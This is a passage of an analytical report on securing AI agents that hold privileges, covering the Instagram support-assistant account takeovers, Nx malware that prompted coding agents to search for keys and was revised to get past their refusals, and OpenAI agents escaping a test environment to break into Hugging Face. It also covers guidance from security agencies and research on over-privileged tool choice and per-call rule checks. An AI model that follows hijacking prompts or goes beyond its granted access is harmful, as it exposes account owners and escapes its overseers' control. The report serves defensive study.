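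This evidence doesn't prove that the attacks continued. People may notice a theft days after it happens, and the Telegram members had a reason to boast because they were advertising accounts for sale. Meta was also sending its own password reset emails that week, which worried users could easily have mistaken for an attack. Still, Stone's claim that the problem was "fixed" was premature. In its letter of 5 June, Meta wrote that it would fix the faulty check before relaunching the tool, so until then it was relying on keeping the tool switched off. In its notice to users, dated 12 June, Meta said it had fixed the bug.

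Most of the firm details come from documents Meta wrote for state attorneys general and for its users. No regulator appears to have published its own findings, so nobody outside the company has confirmed the dates, the count or the cause.

### Whether two-factor authentication protected accounts

The first reports conflicted on whether the attack worked against accounts with two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote on 1 June that changing the email address let attackers complete this step. Android Authority also reported that attackers had bypassed it. Also on 1 June, Krebs on Security reported, citing the people who had released the video, that their method failed on every account with multi-factor authentication.

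The evidence that two-factor authentication prevented takeovers is much stronger. The attackers and Meta agree on this point, and attackers showing off a method have little reason to invent a weakness in it. Meta told Nebraska's attorney general that an intruder could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to say that attackers had targeted protected accounts with password resets but had not taken them over.

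The code that the assistant emailed to attackers may have caused the confusion. It only authorised a new password, though it looks like a second proof of identity. When the attacker then tried to sign in to an account with two-factor authentication, Instagram asked for something else, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Meta's total can't independently settle the matter because it excludes accounts with two-factor authentication.

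Two-factor authentication helped because the attackers could reset a password but not the second factor. That protection disappears if an agent is also allowed to register a new phone.

### A tricked chatbot or a missing check

Most news reports said attackers had persuaded a chatbot to hand over accounts. Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) cites experts who classed the attack as prompt injection. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick.

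Meta gave a different explanation in its letter to Nebraska. It wrote that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a "separate code path". That code should have checked that the email address in the request matched the one on the account, and refused the request if it did not. Instead, it sent the reset link to the stranger's address.

This version fits the published request well, although it also suits Meta, which was promoting the assistant and had much to lose if people thought the AI itself was easy to trick. The attacker's message asks for the kind of help the assistant was there to provide, with no hidden command or elaborate story. Willison (2026) thought the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection and blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to the recovery process in a way that allowed a takeover in one step.

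Both explanations may be partly right. The assistant could have accepted a false claim of ownership and passed the new address to code that failed to check it. To find out how much the model's judgement mattered, an investigator would need Meta's instructions to the model and a record of its tool calls, but Meta's letters include neither.

Whether Meta or the news reports are right, the comparison belongs in a program outside the model, which looks up the address on file and refuses a request that gives a different one. If Meta is right, ordinary software should have compared the two addresses and didn't. If the news reports are right, Meta left a language model to judge whether a stranger owned an account, and no model is guaranteed to judge correctly every time. An attacker can't persuade a program that never interprets the attacker's message. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red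 Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

The program also has to cover every route to a reset. Meta's phrase "separate code path" suggests that the check was missing only from the route behind the assistant, not from the usual one. ServiceNow had a similar problem, where a new way of reaching an old system required weaker proof of identity. A company that connects an agent to its existing recovery system can't assume that the old checks will apply to the agent's requests. Meta said it would review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

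A strict comparison of email addresses would turn away people who have lost their email account along with their password. They need some other proof, such as a code sent to a phone number already on the account. Comparing addresses is easy, but choosing that other proof is difficult whether a person or an agent runs the help desk. Meta appears to have relied on location, which was a poor choice because anyone can fake their location with a VPN.

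### What the assistant contributed

If Meta's explanation is correct, a plain web form with the same bug would have given away the same accounts. In that case, the attack went through the language model, but the bug was the cause. This is a fair objection to treating the case as proof that AI agents are easy to trick.

It is a weaker objection to assuming compromise, since that assumption concerns whether an attacker can use the agent's powers. Meta had built the assistant so that it could complete a recovery without an employee, and TechCrunch reports that no employee took part in the attackers' chats. Before that, recovering a valuable account could take weeks, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security. The delay was hard on genuine owners, but it would also have slowed a thief. Employees handling hundreds of extra requests a day might have noticed a pattern, though they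 might equally have approved the requests.

The attackers reached Instagram customers' accounts, but there is no sign that they reached Meta's staff accounts or the systems that control them. The case is therefore direct evidence about agents that can reset passwords and only indirect evidence about Tier 0. An agent inside a company would normally receive requests from fewer strangers than Instagram's does, but each successful request could do far more harm, because a stolen staff account may give access to payroll, customer records or the company's servers.

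### Malware that put coding agents to work

Attackers have also used agents to search developers' machines for keys and passwords. In August 2025, they did this by publishing malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, on npm, a public library of ready-made code. *The s1ngularity attack* (Winterford, 2025) describes how the malware worked, although it dates the attack to mid-September. Winterford, who runs threat intelligence at Okta, based the article on an interview with Paul McCarty, a researcher at the security company Safety.

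When a developer installed a malicious version, a script ran automatically and checked whether the machine had a command-line coding agent for Claude, Gemini or Amazon's Q. If it found one, it prompted the agent to search the whole file system and list files likely to contain secrets. The targets included SSH keys and access tokens for GitHub, npm and cloud services. Semperis later described almost the same technique, in which an intruder asks an agent what secrets are on a machine.

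The agents did not always follow the malware's prompt. McCarty found at least four versions of it in successive releases, which the attacker had apparently revised to get past refusals, find more files, and save time by skipping ordinary source code. When McCarty tested the prompts, success varied between versions and between Claude and Gemini, and sometimes an agent ignored its safeguards altogether.

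Winterford reports that the attack as a whole exposed thousands of developers' credentials. He does not say how many people lost them or how many the agents found, so it is hard to judge what the AI added. The malware was already running under the developer's account and could have read the same files without an agent, and thieves have long used scripts that search for keys in the usual places. But an agent can work out where an unusual project keeps its secrets, so it may find files that a fixed list of locations would miss.

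Moving keys off developers' machines protects them from both the malware and the agent, so it is a better first fix than removing the agent. Without the agent, the search would have been less flexible, but the malware could still have read the keys.

Better resistance to prompt injection would probably not have helped much either. Model developers train models to distrust instructions in outside text, such as a web page or an email. The Nx malware started the agent and prompted it directly, so the request would have looked like one from the developer using the machine. The agent could have refused only by recognising that the task was suspicious, but a developer might have a good reason to look for stray passwords, such as checking a project before publishing it.

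### Harm without an outside attacker

Another Meta agent caused a critical security incident earlier in 2026, though this time nobody was trying to steal anything. Tangermann cites a March report by the news site The Information that the agent, which Meta used internally, exposed sensitive user data to people not authorised to see it.

That description leaves out how the agent got the data, how many people saw it and whether a permission check failed. Training a model to resist hostile text would not have prevented this harm or the altered gym bookings in Australia.

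Agents can also carry out attacks themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the evaluator METR described in August.

### Comparison with human help desks

People who answer support calls have the same weakness. In 2025, intruders got into the British retailer Marks and Spencer by impersonation, its chairman told a parliamentary committee. They had reportedly persuaded a help desk to reset a password. The company lost money and had to stop taking online orders for weeks.

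Thieves had ways to steal valuable Instagram names before Meta introduced the assistant. TechCrunch lists tricking the owner into giving up a password, taking over the owner's phone number and bribing phone company employees. These methods take more work for each account than telling an assistant about a new email address, which takes a few minutes. The attacker can also repeat the same message for the next victim.

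The clearest difference is that a request that gets past an agent will often work again, because every customer deals with the same software. A caller who deceives one employee may fail with the next, who is more suspicious or remembers a similar call from that morning. In the Instagram case, the missing check made it almost certain that the attack would work repeatedly, since the code would have behaved the same way for any unprotected account.

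The same uniformity helps the defender once somebody notices an attack. Meta stopped using its tool on the day it discovered the attacks, whereas a company whose staff keep falling for impostors has to retrain all of them, and some may forget the training. An agent also can't take a bribe. These advantages make it wrong to assume that a human help desk is safer.

Nobody has published the figures needed for a fair comparison. It would require the share of fraudulent requests that each kind of help desk approves under the same rules for proving identity, since both will give accounts away if the rules are bad.

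### Why these cases cannot give a rate

The rate at which AI agents are compromised can't be calculated, because there is no count of compromises or of agents exposed to attack. Even the Instagram case is hard to count, because it could be one compromised agent, 20,225 separate compromises, or, if Meta's explanation is right, an ordinary software bug that belongs in different statistics. The attack's success rate can't be calculated either, because Meta has not said how many requests failed.

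The cases that become public are not typical. Meta sent its letters because US states require companies to report certain leaks of personal data. The Nx malware was on a public site where researchers could examine it, and a news report revealed the internal incident at Meta. An intruder who used an agent to change a company's sign-in rules might expose no personal data, and the company might then have no duty to tell anyone. The surveys also found that many organisations can't reconstruct what their agents did, so some victims may not know that an agent was involved.

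Estimates of the risk depend heavily on how many compromises become public. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 organisations run help-desk agents and one of them reports a compromise in a year. If every compromise became public, the annual rate would be 0.02%. If only one in fifty did, the rate would be 1%, and an organisation would have reason to spend fifty times as much on containing the damage. The published cases are compatible with either rate.

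These attacks are stronger evidence about how attackers behave. The people who took over the Instagram accounts made an obvious request and kept using it for as long as it worked. The Nx attacker used at least four versions of a prompt. An organisation that lets an agent reset passwords should expect strangers to try a simple request first, then a different one if it fails.

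## What security agencies advise, and the objections

Nobody can yet calculate how often attackers compromise AI agents, so organisations have to rely partly on expert judgement when deciding how much access to give the agents. The most authoritative example is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published on 1 May 2026. It wrote the document with CISA and the NSA in the United States and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. All five countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance.

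The guidance contains no experiments or incident counts, and its scenarios are hypothetical. The agencies admit that gaps in current testing methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They may know of undisclosed attacks, but readers can't check this. Unlike the companies behind most of the surveys, the agencies have no security products to sell. They may still lean towards caution, since they are more likely to be criticised for a breach than for help-desk delays.

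### The risks the agencies describe

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups:

- Privilege: an agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals its credentials and poses as it.
- Design and configuration: the system is set up badly, for example by checking permissions only when the agent starts.
- Behaviour: the agent pursues its goal in a harmful way. An agent told to keep a system running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
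- Structure: a fault in one agent or tool spreads to others connected to it.
- Accountability: nobody can work out which agent or decision caused an outcome.

In one scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews this access only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, because the actions look like a trusted agent's normal work in the logs.

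In another scenario, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The company adds another supplier's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on permission decisions made at start-up, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should require a new check for every request. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

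Both attacks begin with a compromised tool or component. Most of the flaws disclosed in real products were likewise in the software around the model. According to Meta's dates, the Instagram attackers had been taking over accounts for two weeks when the guidance came out.

### How strict the advice is

The agencies tell organisations never to give agents "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems", and to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They don't mention password resets, but an agent that performs them goes beyond what this advice allows, because a reset can determine who gets into an account. A company might object that resetting an ordinary employee's password is low-risk because the help desk can reset it again, but a second reset can't undo an intruder having already read or copied data.

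Other parts of the guidance are less strict. The agencies recommend just-in-time credentials for privileged actions, fresh cryptographic proof of an agent's identity before every privileged call, and human approval when the stakes are high. An organisation that kept its agents to low-risk tasks would have little use for these measures. In their conclusion, the agencies also write of "beginning with" low-risk tasks, and they link their caution to the fact that today's standards and tests are still immature. They probably want organisations to keep agents out of privileged work for now, but expect some to go ahead anyway.

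Later advice favours gradual adoption more strongly. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope", but still referred them to the May guidance. The UK's NCSC published interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models had acted without approval. The agency recommends sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

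The six agencies ask organisations to assume only that agents "may behave unexpectedly", to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, and to test how they would recover from an agent's compromise. They therefore endorse designing for compromise, but their advice does not support Semperis' forecast that agents with sensitive access "will eventually be compromised".

### What NIST and OWASP add

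NIST has so far asked more questions than it has answered. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe a possible project for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. They ask how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. The second question assumes that some injections will succeed.

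One of their proposed use cases is an agent that analyses security information and recommends or takes action. They say it carries "an elevated risk" because the data is sensitive. One part of the US government is therefore considering how to secure a kind of agent that CISA and the NSA advise organisations not to use yet.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the February paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE offers a summary of them on its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence", and invites more comments. It has not yet drafted a project description, so its promised practice guide probably won't appear soon. In September, NIST (2026) completed separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

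OWASP published its list of ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. One entry, "Identity & Privilege Abuse", covers leaked credentials that let agents act far beyond their intended scope. Others cover hijacked goals and the misuse of legitimate tools. OWASP (2025) designed the entries in response to real incidents, so the list has a firmer factual basis than the Five Eyes scenarios, but it doesn't show how often each problem occurs. In *OWASP ASI03*, PointGuard AI, which sells controls for agents, gives another example for the identity entry, in which an attacker registers a fake agent with a name like "Admin Helper" so that the system trusts it.

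### New identity standards or better use of old ones

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, calls existing identity standards the foundation for agents. These include OAuth 2.0, which lets a user give a program limited access through a token, and SPIFFE, which gives running software a cryptographic identity. Fisher and Galluzzo accept that the standards will have to evolve, but point out that organisations can already issue short-lived, narrow credentials and that many instead give agents an employee's password or a permanent API key.

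Others think traditional identity management doesn't suit agents. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) says it fails because it assumes long-lived human accounts, whereas an agent may be short-lived, update itself and act for many users at once. The coalition, an industry group, proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to facts that a system can verify, such as a signature of its current code and model. The system would check these facts whenever the agent did something critical. In a comment on NIST's post, the company Hushmesh called for "a new architectural foundation", which it has spent several years working on.

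The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, but warn that rules designed for people don't always work for agents and that the relevant standards are immature.

The known cases mostly support NIST. In the Entra, ServiceNow and Instagram failures, the software omitted or weakened a check that needed no new standard. Signing an agent's code and model would not stop prompt injection, because an agent that follows instructions in a malicious ticket still has the same code and model. The coalition's scheme would help more against an attacker who alters the agent itself, and it could make logs easier to trace. In August, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

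### Old access problems in new software

The best argument against treating agents as a special danger is that much of the official advice would apply equally to a nightly backup script. Excess permissions, shared passwords and keys left in files caused breaches long before companies used language models. Fisher and Galluzzo themselves describe many of the challenges as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". A company might therefore gain more by fixing these problems across all its software accounts than by making a special rule for agents.

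This argument is largely right about the remedies, but it doesn't follow that agents add no risk. A ticket from a stranger may be enough to make an agent use a permission that a backup script would not use.

Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even an agent with narrow permissions may exploit a vulnerability or use abandoned credentials it finds. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July are an extreme example. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, they escaped their test environment partly by finding and exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, so the case is better evidence of what such models can do than of how they normally behave at work.

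### Human help desks as the alternative

If a company doesn't let an agent reset passwords, its staff will usually reset them, and impostors deceive staff too, as happened at Marks and Spencer. An agent doesn't get tired at the end of a shift and might well approve a smaller share of fraudulent requests than people do, in which case banning it from resetting passwords would make accounts less safe.

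The number of fraudulent requests matters as much as the share that succeed. In a hypothetical example, help-desk staff approve 2% of fraudulent requests and an agent approves 0.1%. An impostor who phones the staff 20 times a month succeeds 0.4 times on average, while an attacker who sends the agent 5,000 automated requests a month succeeds five times on average. If the company can limit the attacker to 20 requests a month, the agent's average falls to 0.02, one-twentieth of the staff's. That limit may be difficult to enforce when an attacker can use a different name and address for each request.

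An agent may also miss things that would make an employee suspicious. The technology news site DIGIT reports that the NCSC reminds organisations that an agent "does not have common sense or human traits" and may interpret instructions literally. In an example from the Five Eyes guidance, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and, "while you are at it", clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

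The design rule should still apply to agents even if they prove harder to deceive than people. In that case, people's greater vulnerability would be a reason to apply the rule to them too, by limiting what any one member of the help desk can do.

### The cost of keeping agents out

Delays keep employees from working while they wait for password resets, and give intruders more time to act while the security team is asleep. The Five Eyes countries recognise the value of faster defence. The Australian Signals Directorate thinks agents could become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders", and *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* (Berger, 2026) reports that the alliance urged companies in June to adopt AI. But an agent restricted to non-sensitive tasks can't shut out an intruder overnight, because suspending a stolen account requires permission to change someone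 else's access.

An agent doesn't need every privilege to do this. If it can suspend accounts but can't set passwords or create administrators, an attacker who hijacks it can disrupt the company but gains no new way in. Staff can restore a wrongly suspended account, and a limit on suspensions per hour would prevent the attacker from locking everyone out at once. Letting an agent suspend accounts would still break the agencies' rule about low-risk tasks, though it follows their advice to favour reversible actions.

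The value of faster service is easier to estimate. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 resets a year, and each saves 20 minutes of an employee's time, worth €40 an hour. The agent saves about €133,000 a year. In the earlier invented example, the agent had a 2% annual chance of a compromise that would cost €10 million, so the expected loss was €200,000 a year, more than the agent saves. Containment that limits the loss to €1 million would cut that to €20,000, leaving about €113,000 a year to pay for the containment and the agent.

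If better models cut the chance of compromise to 0.2%, the agent would be worth having even without containment, unless it could control the identity system, in which case a compromise would cost far more.

### Choosing what to protect first

A security team with a limited budget may object that assuming compromise doesn't tell it where to start, since any agent, employee, laptop or supplier may be under an attacker's control. Taken literally, the assumption also covers the people who approve an agent's actions and the software that monitors it, which would leave no safeguard to rely on. The Five Eyes guidance does little to help a team set priorities, since it lists more than 100 recommended practices by stage of development, not by importance.

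Assuming compromise helps when the team takes one component at a time and asks what an attacker who controlled it could do next. An agent that summarises public web pages and has no other access would give an attacker almost nothing. An agent that resets ordinary employees' passwords may give the attacker thousands of accounts, and one that can change administrators' accounts may give them control of the whole organisation. The team should start with the last of these. Monitoring and approval remain useful as long as an attacker who controls the agent doesn't automatically control them too.

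This ranking is based only on potential damage, so a team should also consider how easily an attacker could reach each agent. If two agents have the same permissions, the one that reads tickets from strangers needs attention before the one that reads only internal reports. The agencies similarly advise organisations to classify agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

### Three positions on privileged work

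People who accept that agents can be hijacked still disagree about how much access to give them. The difference is easiest to see with an agent that handles forgotten passwords:

| Position | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Keep agents out of privileged work | Take down the request and pass it to a person, who resets the password |
| Admit agents under strict limits | Reset ordinary employees' passwords after a separate system has verified who is asking |
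| Treat agents like privileged employees | Reset any password that a member of the help-desk staff could |

The six agencies take the first position in their May guidance, at least until standards and tests improve. According to DIGIT, the NCSC's version is conditional, treating an agent as not ready if an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain the agent's actions. An organisation that can do all three might therefore move on to strict limits.

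Strict limits have the most support. The later advice from the Australian and British agencies favors them, as do the recommendations of Semperis, Okta and Anthropic. These companies sell agents or products for securing them, so they have a commercial interest in customers using agents for sensitive work and believing that agents need special controls. *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026), published by Auth0, an Okta company that sells identity software, goes too far in calling such a layer the best way to stop an agent's goals from being hijacked. A hijacked agent will still pass an identity check, though the check can limit what the agent does.

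More companies treat agents like privileged employees than argue for it in print. Many organisations in EMA's survey gave new agents broad standing access, as companies often do with staff, and Meta let its assistant complete account recoveries alone. Companies that do this could save on support staff, and they can argue that the same rules should apply to employees and agents with the same access. But because a company can also question an employee about a strange request or dismiss one who breaks the rules, the controls it applies to privileged staff are a minimum for an agent.

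Whether to keep agents out or admit them under strict limits depends largely on how well those limits work, and the Five Eyes agencies cite no tests of the limits they recommend.

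## Limiting what an agent may do: mechanisms and test results

The basic limit on a privileged agent is least privilege, a rule Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. They wrote that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. They also said the system should check every access to every object, even if the program had passed an earlier check.

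Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent because its tasks vary. A backup script reads the same folders every night, while a help-desk agent may fix a VPN setting for one employee and reset a password for the next. Permissions that cover every task the agent might receive give it more access than any single task needs.

### Five levels of least privilege

Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege to agents at five levels. In the examples below, an agent resets passwords and can hand part of the work to a second agent, called a sub-agent.

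| Level | What the organisation limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which tools the agent can see | It has a reset tool, but no tool for creating administrators |
| Invocation | Whether the current step may call a tool | It can call the reset tool only after an identity check |
| Arguments | The values the agent may put in the call | It can reset only the account of the person who passed the check |
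| Data | How much information a tool returns | A search returns one username, not the whole staff list |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A sub-agent that summarises tickets gets no reset tool |

For password resets, the limit on arguments matters most, because an agent with only one tool can still do great harm if that tool accepts any account name. Developers often have to add this limit themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined two popular agent frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let developers choose which tools an agent gets, but by default they don't check whether the agent is authorised to use the values in each call.

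The timing of the limit also matters. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a permission system for coding agents that sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any of the project's files. Text planted in a file might still persuade the main agent to give a sub-agent more permissions than it needs, but the sub-agent cannot receive any above the ceiling.

### One password reset under these limits

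Suppose that Dana, who works in payroll, has forgotten her password. A safe design could work like this:

1. Dana tells the agent that she is locked out. The agent sends her to an identity check, which is an ordinary program with no language model.
2. The program sends a code to the phone number already on Dana's account. She enters the code on the program's own page, so the agent never sees it.
3. The program issues an access token that permits one reset of Dana's account and expires after five minutes.
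4. The agent passes the token to the reset service and asks for a reset.
5. The service checks that the identity program issued the token, that it is still valid, and that it covers the account in the request. Nothing the agent writes can change the result.
6. The service sends a link for choosing a new password to Dana's phone, again without showing it to the agent.

The language model still works out what Dana needs and guides her through the process, but it no longer verifies her identity. If a stranger's ticket persuades the agent to try to reset the finance director's password, the service refuses because the agent has no token for that account. The method that worked on Instagram would also fail, because the program doesn't accept new contact details from the person asking.

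Short-lived tokens greatly reduce the number of accounts at risk at any moment. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and an agent with standing permission to reset any password. All 5,000 accounts are then at risk all the time. If the agent instead needs a new five-minute token for each reset, each token works for only one account, and the agent does 10,000 resets a year, the tokens are valid for a total of at most 50,000 minutes. Divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, that is an average of fewer than 0.1 accounts at risk.

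An attacker who controlled the agent for a week could still see about 190 tokens by waiting for them to arrive. Because the last step of the design limits their use, he could trigger only resets that employees had already asked for, and the links would go to the employees' phones.

The design depends on the identity check. Someone who has taken over Dana's phone number will pass it, and a bug in the program could let anyone pass. The program also needs stronger protection than the agent, because an attacker who controls the program can issue himself a token for any account it covers.

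### Whose permission the agent is using

When an employee can sign in, the agent can work with her permissions as well as its own. A delegated token identifies both the user and the agent acting for her. OAuth 2.0's Token Exchange extension supports this. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends checking every tool call against a written policy before it runs, and passing both identities to that check.

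Suppose a sales clerk asks an agent to open the company's salary file. The agent is allowed to open it for the head of payroll, so a file service that checked only the agent's permissions would show the clerk everyone's salary. With a delegated token, the service can require both the clerk and the agent to have permission, and it refuses the request because the clerk has none. This solves Hardy's confused deputy problem for a user who has signed in. The log can also show which agent opened a file and for whom, which many of the surveyed organisations could not work out.

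A delegated token doesn't show that the user wanted the action. The head of payroll might ask the agent to summarise an email, and text planted in that email could make the agent send the salary file to a stranger. The head of payroll and the agent both have permission to open the file. Stopping this attack requires a limit that depends on the task, such as a rule that an agent summarising an email can't open other files or send messages.

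### Keys that an agent can use but not copy

SSH and encryption keys need a different kind of limit, because anyone who copies a key can use it elsewhere without the agent. The remedy is to let the agent use a key without holding it.

SSH certificates limit how long a stolen key is useful. A central service signs the user's public key, the non-secret half of the key pair, together with a list of permitted account names and an expiry time. Servers accept any login that the service has signed for, so administrators don't have to add and remove individual keys on each server. An agent might get a certificate that lasts ten minutes and works only for the account that restarts a website. A thief who copied the certificate and its private key would have at most ten minutes to use them. But this benefit is lost if the agent's computer also stores a permanent password for the signing service.

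Software can't copy a private key held in hardware. A security chip or small USB device creates the key and never releases it. To log in, a program sends the device some data and gets back a signature that only this key could have produced. Cloud key-management services similarly decrypt data on request without revealing the encryption key. If the developers' private keys had been held in hardware, the malware that searched their machines through their coding agents would have found none to copy.

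A broker does the same job for passwords and access tokens. MiniScope (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), a research system, sits between an agent and services such as Gmail and Slack. When the agent requests an action, MiniScope checks it against the permissions the user has granted. If the action is allowed, MiniScope adds the user's real credentials and passes the request on. The language model never receives the credentials.

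Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, goes further and argues that an agent can't misuse a credential that doesn't exist in its context. This is true if the agent has no way to use the credential. But if a broker or a chip will use the credential on the agent's behalf, a hijacked agent can still request a server login or have a customer's records decrypted, and the request will look the same as a legitimate one. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which an agent with permission to send email leaks sensitive data in a plausible message.

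Separating the agent from its keys still helps, because the attacker has to keep working through the agent, where the organisation can monitor them and cut off their access. But a single login could be enough for the attacker to add their own key to the server, so the organisation also has to limit how the agent uses a key. An SSH certificate can restrict its holder to a single command, and a decryption service can limit how many records it decrypts per hour. At 50 records an hour, an attacker would have to go unnoticed for about 83 days to decrypt 100,000 customer records.

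### Which tools agents choose when several would do

An organisation could avoid some of this work if an agent with broad permissions used only the ones it needed. Yang, Bu and colleagues tested whether agents do this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (June 2026). They wrote 544 scenarios, each with a task and six tools that could complete it. Three had modest privileges and three had more than the task needed.

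In one scenario, a user asks the agent to record an employee's new manager. The agent can use the standard personnel tool, which checks the change and notifies the people concerned. It can also write directly to the employee database, skipping those checks, or use master credentials to change every company directory at once.

The agent had up to five turns, and the modest tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as excessive if the agent used a powerful tool while it still had a modest one to try. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

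Errors made agents much more likely to use powerful tools. GPT-5.2 started with one in only five scenarios, but switched to one in 13 more after trying one modest tool, and in another 35 after trying two. This matters for help desks and server maintenance, where agents often work on systems that are already failing.

No attacker took part in these tests. Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce excessive choices. Yang and colleagues tried an existing safety training method on two small models. It cut one model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of excessive choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at excessive choices did better and had little effect on Qwen3-8B's general abilities, but that model still made such choices in 27% of scenarios.

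Another possible cause is that agents don't know how powerful their tools are. In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran the 544 scenarios on eight models with a label on each tool, such as "administer, cost 8/10" (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*). Every less powerful tool failed on its first call and worked on its second, so an agent never needed a more powerful one.

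The table shows how often five of the models used a powerful tool too early, measured as in the June study, and how often they completed the task without using one. The agent's instruction was to use the minimum necessary permissions and to retry tools at the same level after an error.

| Model | Too early: no label | Too early: label | Too early: label and instruction | Completed safely: no label | Completed safely: label | Completed safely: label and instruction |
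|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 20.0% |

On most models, labels mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool, although they look very effective by the first measure. With labels alone, Qwen3.5-397B typically tried all three modest tools, got an error from each, and then used the powerful one. This no longer counted as too early, even though a second call to any of the modest tools would have worked. Adding the instruction made agents much more likely to retry.

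The content of the privilege labels matters, because labels with irrelevant information, such as a tool's response time, did not reduce early use on any model. The labels don't have to be exact, since most of the effect on two small models remained when Parkinson and colleagues randomized 30% of the label values.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed few tasks because it usually tried each of the less powerful tools once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is safe but does little to help a user who is locked out. Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool at some point in 57% of scenarios, even with labels and the instruction. To rule this out, an organisation has to remove the tool or block the call.

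### Rules for each tool call

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call an agent makes against a list of rules. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. At first the rules let the agent search only for that email. The to-do list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes extra rules that allow the agent to read email and post there. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

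Planted text could also deceive the language model that writes the rules, so Progent uses a solver, a program that works out logically whether the new rules allow any call the old ones did not. Progent applies tighter rules automatically, but looser ones need approval. Only 6% of the proposed changes in the tests loosened the rules.

On the AgentDojo tests, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks against an agent running GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another set of tests, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent. To imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues had the system approve all looser rules automatically, so these results did not depend on anyone spotting an attack. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded.

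*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when writing such rules by hand, and that hostile text may cause an update to loosen them. The approval step prevents such loosening only if the approver recognises the attack. Progent also can't stop an attack that changes only what the agent tells its user, because such an attack involves no tool call.

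*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) adjusts which tools the agent has at each step. Tools that only read information stay available, while tools that change something are available only in steps that need them. A second language model must also compare each proposed change with a summary of the task so far and approve it.

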